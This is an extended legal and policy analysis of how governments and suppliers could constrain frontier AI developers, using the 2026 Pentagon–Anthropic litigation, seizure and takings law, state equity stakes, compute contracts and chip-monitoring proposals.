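Forced retraining would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Some agencies believe the Act lets them order products that a company doesn't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, disagrees, arguing that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to allow this. The Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of presidents who claim vast powers under vaguely worded laws, and relied on that principle when it struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government's best argument is that the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology.

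The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, saying that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give it. But the FBI was using a much vaguer law, and the Defense Production Act does at least authorise compulsion. Anthropic could also argue that retraining would force it to express values it rejects, in breach of the First Amendment. No court has settled whether training a model is speech.

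An order to retrain would also be hard to supervise. Researchers who disliked the work could do it slowly or badly, and an official would struggle to tell reluctance from a real technical failure.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own versions, called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov permitted some uses forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. They still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

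In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

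The Pentagon's argument has some merit, because elected governments are supposed to decide how armies fight, within the law, and a commander cannot easily plan around a supplier's policy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, stresses the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. But the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

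On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is indispensable.

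Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon completed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March its negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

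The government never issued the order under the Defense Production Act, but Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful. Anthropic was willing to help with the handover, so nobody found out whether the president could have forced it to.

Anthropic could not have enforced its restrictions by technical means. Once it delivers a model to the Pentagon's systems, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its contractors already had a working copy, so they could have ignored the restrictions, at the risk of a claim for breach of contract. But that copy would not have given them Anthropic's next model, because Claude does not receive updates like ordinary software and Anthropic has to train a replacement.

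### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different statutes, and challenges to them go to different courts. Anthropic sued in both on 9 March.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled first, on 26 March. She found in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* (2026) that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in the press. She counted the loss of constitutional rights and the damage to Anthropic's reputation and business as irreparable harm. Three deals worth more than $180 million in total had collapsed just before closing, and the company's finance chief expected to lose between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Lin counted these financial losses as irreparable too, because Anthropic could not have recovered the money from the government. She required Anthropic to post $100 in security.

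The *Preliminary Injunction Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California barred federal agencies from carrying out the measures but left the Pentagon free to use lawful means to stop buying Claude.

On 8 April, three appeal judges in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while they considered the case. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but described it as mainly financial because the company had not shown that it was speaking any less freely. The judges weighed this "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the burden of making the military keep an unwanted supplier during a war.

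The two courts disagreed more about how much an order would harm the government than about Anthropic's losses. Lin thought her injunction placed almost no burden on the government, because the Pentagon could still change suppliers. The Washington judges thought a suspension would interfere with military operations. A developer can therefore prove irreparable harm and still lose at this stage, as the environmental groups did in the Navy sonar case.

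On 27 August Lin gave her final ruling, largely for Anthropic. She held that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied the company a hearing. The statute in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage or subversion. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the decision. Lin again found irreparable harm, partly because nobody had rebutted Anthropic's estimate that its defence-related revenue would fall by 50% to 100%.

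The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. The court also accepted that the Pentagon had acted over the contract rather than Anthropic's public statements, and that a hearing after it acted was enough. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

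Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" alongside the words around it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced terms the government disliked. The National Law Review article makes a similar point about software companies, most of which can send out updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Henderson's reading seems more persuasive, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the majority's reading would let the Pentagon designate all of them.

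| Date in 2026 | Court | Irreparable harm to Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Likely, to its rights, reputation and business | Preliminary injunction against the government |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Likely to some degree, mainly financial | Designation stays in force during the case |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | Proved | Final ruling largely for Anthropic |
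| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Not relevant, because Anthropic's claims failed | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Both final rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic against the government-wide ban and the much wider boycott that Hegseth announced.

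Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had taken a law aimed at hostile foreigners and applied it to "every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open as of mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

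Congress could settle the question sooner. By late July, a defence bill contained wording that would stop the Pentagon from designating an American company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Why a president cannot simply seize a developer

A supply-chain designation takes away a company's customers but leaves its owners in control. The leading case on seizure began in April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War. President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The steel companies sued and won in the Supreme Court within eight weeks, by six votes to three.

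In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorised Truman to seize the steel mills. Two statutes allowed seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. Five years earlier, Congress had considered a general power to seize factories in labour disputes but left it out of the law it passed.

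Lawyers now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential actions by their relation to what Congress has decided:

- The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action.
- When Congress has said nothing, the answer is uncertain and may depend on events.
- The president's power is weakest when Congress has opposed the action, as Jackson thought it had in 1952.

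Owners usually cannot get an injunction against a lawful seizure, because they can sue for compensation and so the harm is not irreparable. The steel companies in *Youngstown* could get one, partly because it was doubtful whether the government had to pay for an unauthorised seizure, and partly because the damage to a working business would be hard to measure. Both reasons would apply at least as strongly to an AI developer.

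*Youngstown* is less useful against a president who only refuses to buy. Anthropic relied on it to challenge Trump's order to the federal agencies, and this was the only major claim the company lost before Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court held that Anthropic had mentioned some procurement statutes in passing but had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional authority.

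### Seizures that Congress had authorised

American presidents have seized very large businesses when Congress has given permission. Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a 1916 law, and the government ran them until March 1920. During the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt seized coal mines, factories and, in 1944, the retailer Montgomery Ward. Soldiers carried the retailer's chairman out of his office after he refused to leave.

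The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition equipment and materials for defence, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. An official who seized model weights under today's Act would have to explain how it still authorises seizure.

A narrower power remains in the Military Selective Service Act. The president can order supplies that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces and, if a company refuses or fails to deliver, take immediate possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" to produce them. A data centre might count as a facility, but the order has to be for "articles or materials", which does not naturally describe access to a chatbot. Congress would also first have to approve buying a model solely for military use.

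The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the main economic emergency statute, concerns foreign threats and foreign property. After declaring an emergency, the president can freeze property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The president can confiscate it only if the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from foreigners who took part. An order under the act might freeze foreign shareholders' stakes in an American developer, but it would not give the government the developer's weights.

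Britain's Parliament can act far more quickly. On 12 April 2025 it passed a law in a single day that let a minister direct the running of British Steel's Scunthorpe works, whose Chinese owner was planning to close the blast furnaces. The owner kept its shares. If the US Congress were alarmed enough, it could also pass such a law for AI, and Jackson's opinion suggests that judges would then give the president the most latitude.

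### What the government would have to pay

Courts normally set just compensation for a taking at fair market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. They measure the owner's loss, so the property's usefulness to the government does not affect the amount.

The right to compensation covers model weights if the law treats them as trade secrets. The Supreme Court held in 1984, in a case about Monsanto's pesticide data, that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Nobody has yet had to price a frontier model in court, and the standard methods would produce very different valuations.

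Suppose a developer has a market value of $800 billion and spent $4 billion training its best model. After running costs, the model earns $2 billion in its first month, and its earnings then fall by 10% a month as competitors catch up. Its total earnings would be 2 ÷ 0.1, or $20 billion. The government seizes the weights, and the developer's market value drops to $500 billion. All these figures are invented.

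| Method | Value of the weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training a replacement | $4 billion | Ignores the sales lost in the meantime |
| Expected future earnings | $20 billion | Depends on how quickly competitors improve |
| Fall in the company's market value | $300 billion | Includes investors' fear of further seizures |

A court would probably start from expected earnings, because a buyer of the model would be paying for those. The developer would push for the third figure. Courts do not usually compensate owners for wider damage to their business, but one exception fits AI fairly well. During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry in Omaha, and the owner had no other plant where it could serve its customers. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for any lasting damage to the laundry's customer base as well as for the use of the building.

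If the government barred a developer from using its own model, the developer could make the same argument. If the government took only a copy and let the developer keep using the model, the loss would look more like an unpaid licence fee, plus an amount for the added risk of a leak.

Taking the whole company would be simpler to price but almost impossible to afford. Buying Anthropic at its opening valuation would cost about $2 trillion, more than the record $1.5 trillion that CBS News reported the Trump administration wants for the annual defence budget. Rumours of the purchase would also move the share price, and the two sides would argue over how much of the change to disregard.

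Governments rarely have to pay compensation when they forbid a dangerous activity. Banning anyone from running a model could therefore cost a government nothing, while taking the model into public ownership might cost billions. This gives officials a strong financial reason to prefer a ban, even when careful public custody of the weights would be safer.

### Shares by agreement

A government can avoid most of these problems if the company agrees to sell or give it shares. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of Intel, the chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. It paid with grants it had already awarded to Intel, mostly under the CHIPS Act of 2022. The government has no seat on Intel's board and promised to vote with the board on most matters.

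The legal basis for this is doubtful. The CHIPS Act authorizes grants, loans and loan guarantees for chip factories, but does not explicitly authorize buying shares. The government can cite a clause that lets the Commerce Secretary use other kinds of transaction. Critics answer that Congress would be unlikely to hide a power to buy stakes in private companies in such a clause.

Even when the government has no legal power to take shares in a company, a court can block it only if someone entitled to sue does so. In 2008 the US government took nearly 80% of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. A trial judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand shares, but awarded the shareholders nothing because they would otherwise have lost everything in bankruptcy. Two years later an appeals court threw out the claim because it belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not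 to sue. An AI developer that gives the government shares in exchange for goodwill is also unlikely to sue.

OpenAI has reportedly floated giving the US government a 5% stake, which would be worth $50 billion if the company were valued at $1 trillion. A shareholder might call this gift corporate waste, though the directors could say they expected something valuable in return, such as fewer legal obstacles. Issuing the new shares would reduce the OpenAI Foundation's stake from 26% to 24.7%, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware might ask why a charity should give up part of its investment.

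Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a far larger public stake of 50% in the leading AI companies. If a law forced developers to hand over the shares without compensation, they would call it a taking. They could cite a 2015 Supreme Court case about federal rules that had required raisin growers to give up 47% of their crop in one year. The Court held that this was a taking and required compensation, even though the growers might still have received some of the proceeds. Supporters could try to design the transfer as a tax, which does not require compensation, but a tax payable only in shares and only by a few companies would clearly be open to legal challenge.

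The size of a stake is also a poor guide to the control it gives. The table assumes that the government receives newly issued shares with one vote each, all shareholders vote, and the developers keep their current rules.

| Government's stake in the voting shares | A company with one class of shares | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% of the vote | About 2.5% of the vote on general matters | 5% of a vote to remove directors, and no right to appoint any |
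| 50% | Can block any proposal but needs one more vote to pass it | About 25%, so the founders can still outvote it | Can block a removal, and can force one with 45% of the votes outside the Foundation |

Sanders's 50% stake would therefore not give the government control of either developer unless the law also rewrote their charters. The Foundation would still appoint every OpenAI director, including replacements for any the government removed.

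A very small holding with special rights can give a government far more power than a large ordinary one. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a single "golden share". It lets the president appoint one director and veto several kinds of decision, including certain plant closures and moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. In China, a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary in 2021 and got a board seat with it. A golden share in an AI developer could carry a veto over releasing a model, which would be more useful to a cautious government than half of the ordinary shares.

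### The case for public control and the case against

Supporters of public control argue that a developer's shareholders would not bear all the losses from a catastrophe, whereas a public owner would at least answer to the people at risk. A public owner could also guard the weights with a state's resources and slow down without worrying about its share price. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would set up its own project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028, because no private company could protect such a system from foreign spies.

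Another argument for a public stake is that it would give everyone a share of the income from AI. If AI takes over much of the work that people now do for wages, most of that income may otherwise go to whoever owns the models. Non-voting shares or a tax would serve this purpose equally well without giving the state control.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for years against state control of AI. He expects it to slow innovation, and warns that concentrating such a powerful technology in a government's hands is itself dangerous. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports the warning. The government wanted to remove Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous killing, but could not because it did not own the company. If it had, it could have removed them without a negotiation, a public argument or a lawsuit.

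This supports the opposite conclusion for anyone who thinks Amodei should not have been making the decision either. Nobody elected him, and another developer's chief executive might choose worse limits or none. Laws on military AI and surveillance would address that complaint more directly than a change of owner, and they would bind both public and private developers.

Public ownership has a mixed safety record too. The US government owned the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, where private contractors made parts for nuclear weapons. In 1989 the FBI raided the plant over environmental crimes. A government that owns a dangerous facility also has to investigate it. Finding problems would embarrass the government and require it to pay for repairs, so it may be tempted to keep them secret. If it owned shares in an AI developer, it would have a further conflict of interest, because every profitable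 release would raise their value.

The case for full nationalisation looks weak while less drastic measures are largely untried. A golden share with a veto over releases, or a law requiring approval for them, would address the danger to the public without giving one government sole control over the most capable models. The case for nationalisation would be stronger if the models themselves became weapons too dangerous for any private company to hold, as Congress concluded about nuclear bombs in 1946.

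### If the staff leave

Even a lawful, fully paid takeover might leave the government with technology that soon becomes outdated, because it can take weights and chips but cannot make researchers work for it. Within days of OpenAI's board dismissing Sam Altman, the company's employees threatened to leave, and Disney hired most of Character.AI's staff before the bankrupt company could complete the sale of its models. Government pay scales, security vetting and secrecy would drive some people away from a nationalised developer. Compensating shareholders could make this worse, because employees who own shares would have the cash to retire or start a competitor.

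The usual reply is that a change of owner need not change employees' working lives. When Truman seized the steel mills, he left the companies' presidents in charge and told them to run the mills for the government. The government has always owned the Los Alamos laboratory, where the first atomic bombs were built, but the University of California managed it and employed its scientists for more than sixty years. A nationalised developer could keep its managers, salaries and offices under a similar contract, with large bonuses for people who stayed.

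That would probably persuade many employees to stay if they accepted the reason for the takeover. It would work much less well at a company whose staff had joined because of its principles and saw the government as hostile to them. If the government took over only one developer, that developer's competitors would be hiring. Taking over all of them would leave researchers with fewer places to go, but it would cost trillions of dollars, and foreign developers would still be recruiting.

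How much the departures matter depends on what the government wants from the company. It would need most of the researchers to build the next model, but a smaller group of engineers could keep an existing model running. If it only wanted to lock the weights away, it would need the security staff most.

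## Control through chips, data centres and cloud contracts

Whoever owns it, a developer depends on the companies that supply its chips, buildings and power. Anthropic rents most of these. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). If its contract allows, a supplier can withdraw what it rents out without a court order.

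### What each supplier could withdraw

The table shows how a developer in Anthropic's position could lose the main things it rents or buys.

| What the developer uses | Who could withdraw it | On what ground | How fast | What would keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud capacity on a long contract | The cloud company | A serious breach that the developer has not corrected | Usually weeks, but some contracts allow immediate suspension | Work on other clouds |
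| Cloud capacity on a short contract | The cloud company | None needed after the minimum term | 90 days in SpaceX's case | Work on other clouds |
| Data-centre space | The landlord | Unpaid rent or another default | Weeks or months, often through a court | Machines in other buildings |
| Electricity | The utility, the grid operator or a court | Unpaid bills, a grid emergency or missing permits | Minutes in an emergency, months in a lawsuit | Whatever the backup generators can power |
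| New chips | The chipmaker or an export official | Refusal to sell or to grant a licence | At the next delivery | Every chip already installed |

A chipmaker cannot take back chips it has sold, although a lender can sometimes seize them if the borrower defaults. Refusing to sell the next generation would hurt a developer only gradually, as its competitors upgraded. Anthropic told investors that it depends on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most advanced chips, and that tensions with China or trade restrictions could interrupt supplies, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

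Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly cannot be cancelled unless there is a serious, uncorrected breach, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). The three companies also compete with Anthropic, invest in it and buy its models. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes Anthropic's warning that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". A supplier can slow a developer down without cancelling a contract, by delivering late or offering less at the next renewal. The big cloud companies also resell Claude, and if one dropped it, that company's customers would be cut off even while Anthropic's own service kept running.

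Some of Anthropic's computing capacity depends on companies it does not deal with directly. Anthropic has $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that someone can terminate, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If a bank refused to finance a supplier's data centre, Anthropic might never be able to use it.

### Anthropic's lease of Colossus from a competitor

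Of Anthropic's large contracts, the easiest to end is with a competitor, SpaceX. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's xAI a few months earlier. xAI had already moved its own work to the newer Colossus 2, according to TIME's *Musk’s Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI’s Struggles*. Three months before the deal, Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic" and "evil" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*).

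*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) sets out the deal's June terms and the terms that Anthropic published in October. In June the price was $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips in both Colossus centres, and either side could give 90 days' notice after the first three months. Under the October terms, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which it expects to happen in December. Either side can give 90 days' notice from January 2027 under one agreement and from March 2027 under another. Anthropic could therefore lose the first part of this capacity in April 2027 and the rest by early summer.

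SpaceX would not have to give a reason for taking the compute back. Musk said in May that SpaceX had asked for the short lease and that "we might need it back at some point", though he also promised Anthropic a reasonable transition, according to Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*.

Musk has also claimed a much vaguer power, writing on X that SpaceX could take back the computing power if Anthropic's AI were to "harm humanity". The press release did not mention this condition, and Euronews (2026) reported in May that nobody had confirmed whether the contract included it. A social media post would not normally add a term to a signed contract. The cancellation terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from the two companies' filings require only notice and do not mention harm. SpaceX argued to the American securities regulator that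 it did not have to file the agreements themselves.

If the contract contains such a condition, it would matter mainly before the 90-day exit becomes available, or if SpaceX wanted to act in less than 90 days. Anthropic would dispute what counts as harming humanity and who decides, and SpaceX could owe very large damages if a court disagreed with it. After March 2027, SpaceX can avoid that dispute by giving notice under both agreements. It needs no reason to give notice, so it could do so because it thinks Claude is dangerous or because it wants the chips for its own Grok models.

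Colossus 1 mainly runs Claude for users, because its mixture of chips is poorly suited to training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*. If Anthropic lost it, Claude would not necessarily go offline. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing money on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and it treats all its computing power as one pool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Its software also distributes work among four kinds of chip on several clouds. Anthropic could move chips from research to serving customers, so losing Colossus 1 would probably delay its next model more than it would disrupt the current one.

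The delay could still be serious. At $3.1 billion a month, SpaceX's capacity would cost about $37 billion over a year, while Cape Fear Advisors estimates Anthropic's longer-term commitments at about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027. SpaceX's share of the computing power is probably smaller than its share of the spending, because short-term capacity costs more.

Cancellation would cost SpaceX a great deal of revenue too. One unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. SpaceX told the regulator that it could easily rent the chips to someone else because such capacity is scarce. While capacity stays scarce, SpaceX can credibly threaten to cancel. If chips become plentiful, Anthropic will have the better alternatives. No one had reported a cancellation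 notice from either side by 17 November, according to Infobae.

Outsiders who have no contract with either company could also interrupt the supply. In July, TMTPost's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险* reported on a lawsuit seeking a court order to shut down the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, because SpaceX allegedly runs them without the necessary permits. Plaintiffs in such a case do not have to prove anything about the dangers of AI.

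### When Amazon cut off Parler

A developer that lost its cloud provider would probably ask a judge to restore the service while it sued. Parler, a social network with about 15 million accounts that was popular with supporters of Donald Trump, tried this in January 2021. Its provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had told it several times that users' posts violated AWS's acceptable-use policy. Parler did not deny this but said it was working on the problem, according to *Court Rejects Parler’s Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog. Three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS gave Parler little more than a day's notice before taking it offline.

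Parler, a competitor of Twitter, claimed that AWS had conspired with Twitter against it, broken their contract and interfered with its business. The contract gave either side 30 days to correct a serious breach. But other clauses let AWS immediately suspend a customer that was breaking the agreement, and terminate the contract whenever it had grounds to suspend.

Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore Parler's service. According to Justia's *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021), she held that Parler had neither raised serious questions about the merits of its claims nor shown that the balance of hardships tipped sharply in its favour. It therefore failed both the ordinary injunction test and the Ninth Circuit's more lenient version, even though its entire service was down. Parler could still seek damages. Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle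 to get its Trump-friendly social network back* that, when the judge ruled, Parler had only a bare-bones website on a Russian-owned service. It relaunched with another host in mid-February, about five weeks after the cutoff.

A frontier developer would have some advantages over Parler. It spends enough to negotiate its own contract, and a judge might give more weight to the businesses and hospitals that rely on its models. But its cloud provider would be much harder to replace, because it needs hundreds of thousands of scarce chips rather than the ordinary web servers Parler needed, which many companies rent out.

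The case also shows that a long notice period can be misleading. If Anthropic's contracts with Google or Amazon allow immediate suspension for misuse, their non-cancellable terms protect Anthropic less than they appear to. SpaceX's 90-day notice period could likewise be shorter in practice if its agreements contain a suspension clause.

### What governments can reach through suppliers

Governments can use suppliers to disrupt a company they cannot easily reach themselves. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's email and other services, although India had imposed no sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

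For AI, the most developed power of this kind is the chip export licence. Since October 2022, American companies have needed one to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The export-control bureau, BIS, can also extend the requirement by private letter. It did this in April 2025 for Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result. In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on the more powerful H200, and began considering applications to sell it to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The November rule on data centres that serve Chinese-owned companies then tightened the controls again.

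Export licensing gives officials power over foreign developers, and over American developers that want to build data centres abroad. It doesn't stop an American developer from installing chips at home.

Checks on cloud customers are less advanced. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would also have let the department tell a cloud company to restrict or close particular accounts. The department had not adopted it when President Biden left office a year later, and President Trump then revoked the order on which the AI reporting requirement was based. BIS's November rule puts some indirect pressure on data-centre operators to check their customers, because whether a licence is needed depends on who is renting the chips.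 The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let BIS control the renting itself.

Officials also want to know where chips go after a sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. One method is to send a chip a message from a server in a known place and time its reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. This could show that a chip is not in Shanghai, for example, but it could not identify the building the chip is in.

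Nvidia has argued against building any remote off switch into its chips, because hackers could use it too. It has since developed optional software that lets customers track where their chips are, but knowing a chip's location does not stop anyone from using it. In *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, Barnett (2026) suggests that governments could require new chips to stop working unless their location can be verified.

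US officials have no AI-specific power to order a data centre to stop running a model, though Perez has proposed an emergency power over such infrastructure. They do have general powers over electricity. A 2025 Texas law, for instance, requires large new data centres to accept power cuts when the grid runs short. An official who used such a law to stop a dangerous model would face the objection that legislators passed it to prevent blackouts.

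### Why stopping training is easier than stopping use

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to Barnett, but a few chips can run a copy of it. A supplier can therefore interrupt a training run by withdrawing a large data centre, but a finished model can still run almost anywhere. Serving millions of customers takes far more chips, but someone planning a cyberattack does not need to operate at that scale.

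Using several providers protects a developer further. If SpaceX left, Anthropic could still use Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so a complete stop would require all of them to act at about the same time. Competitors that agreed to cut off a customer would risk an antitrust suit, so a coordinated cutoff of a frontier developer would be safer for the suppliers if a government ordered it. Parler brought this kind of antitrust claim, and it failed because there was very little evidence that AWS and Twitter had acted together.

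A developer's suppliers have no power over copies of its model that run on customers' own machines. Anthropic could not shut down the Pentagon's copy of Claude, and neither could a cloud company by cutting off Anthropic. To control such a copy through suppliers, an outsider would have to find out who supplies the customer.

Openly released weights are the hardest to control. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody can recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models are only about four months behind closed ones. Open models handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, up from 13% in April.

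Withdrawing a closed model may therefore keep its abilities from the public for only a few months. The delay could be longer if open developers are partly learning from closed models' answers, because halting closed developers would then slow open ones too. Even a short delay could help if software companies used it to fix flaws that a model can exploit.

### *The Closing Window* and the regime it describes

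Barnett argues that governments may one day want to restrain AI development and discover that they no longer can. The paper, published in August 2026, does not ask them to halt development now. It describes what a halt would require and recommends measures that would keep one possible. The regime has five main parts:

- governments ban training runs above a set amount of computing power;
- they move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres;
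- monitoring equipment checks that nobody uses those chips for banned training;
- officials track new chips from the factory and allow them to go only to monitored data centres;
- governments restrict research that would make the training limit ineffective, and let other countries verify that they are complying with all of this.

The regime would be much less costly because people could keep using existing models. But this only works if those models aren't catastrophically dangerous, which Barnett defines to include models that can substantially help develop a directly dangerous successor. If current models already speed up AI research that much, the regime would have to monitor their use too, even on small clusters.

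Better training methods would also weaken the regime. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, then in three years it would take about 3,700 chips of the same kind at the slower rate (100,000 ÷ 3³), or a single chip at the faster rate (100,000 ÷ 60³ is about 0.5). Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring smaller clusters, which is why the plan includes restrictions on research. Developers could also avoid the limit by spreading one training run across many small clusters.

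Deleting a dangerous model after training would not solve the problem, because developers make many copies of a model as they train it and there is no reliable way to prove to a foreign government that none survives. The Federal Trade Commission had the same difficulty with its deletion orders, although the stakes were much lower. Barnett classes the development of catastrophically dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of untracked chips as difficult.

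The paper therefore recommends that governments locate existing stocks of chips, keep chipmaking in a few places, pay for research into monitoring and require developers to report on dangerous capabilities. It also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and having them rent computing power from large cloud providers instead.

Barnett describes the present cost of these measures as relatively small. That seems too optimistic about the last one, because sending small buyers to cloud providers would give more power to a few companies, several of which develop their own models. A university that rented its chips could lose access to them if their owner chose to withdraw it, as Anthropic could in Memphis.

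International agreement would be even harder to obtain. The United States and China would each have to let the other verify what was in its data centres, including military ones. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces. But monitoring chips is harder than counting missiles because it requires determining what a machine is computing, and existing methods cannot yet withstand a government that wants to cheat.

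Officials could also misuse a network of monitored chips. The June order against Anthropic showed that a government can take a model away from everyone without publishing its evidence, and such a network would make this easier to repeat. Legislators could reduce the danger by requiring a court to approve any shutdown, but that would make shutdowns somewhat slower.

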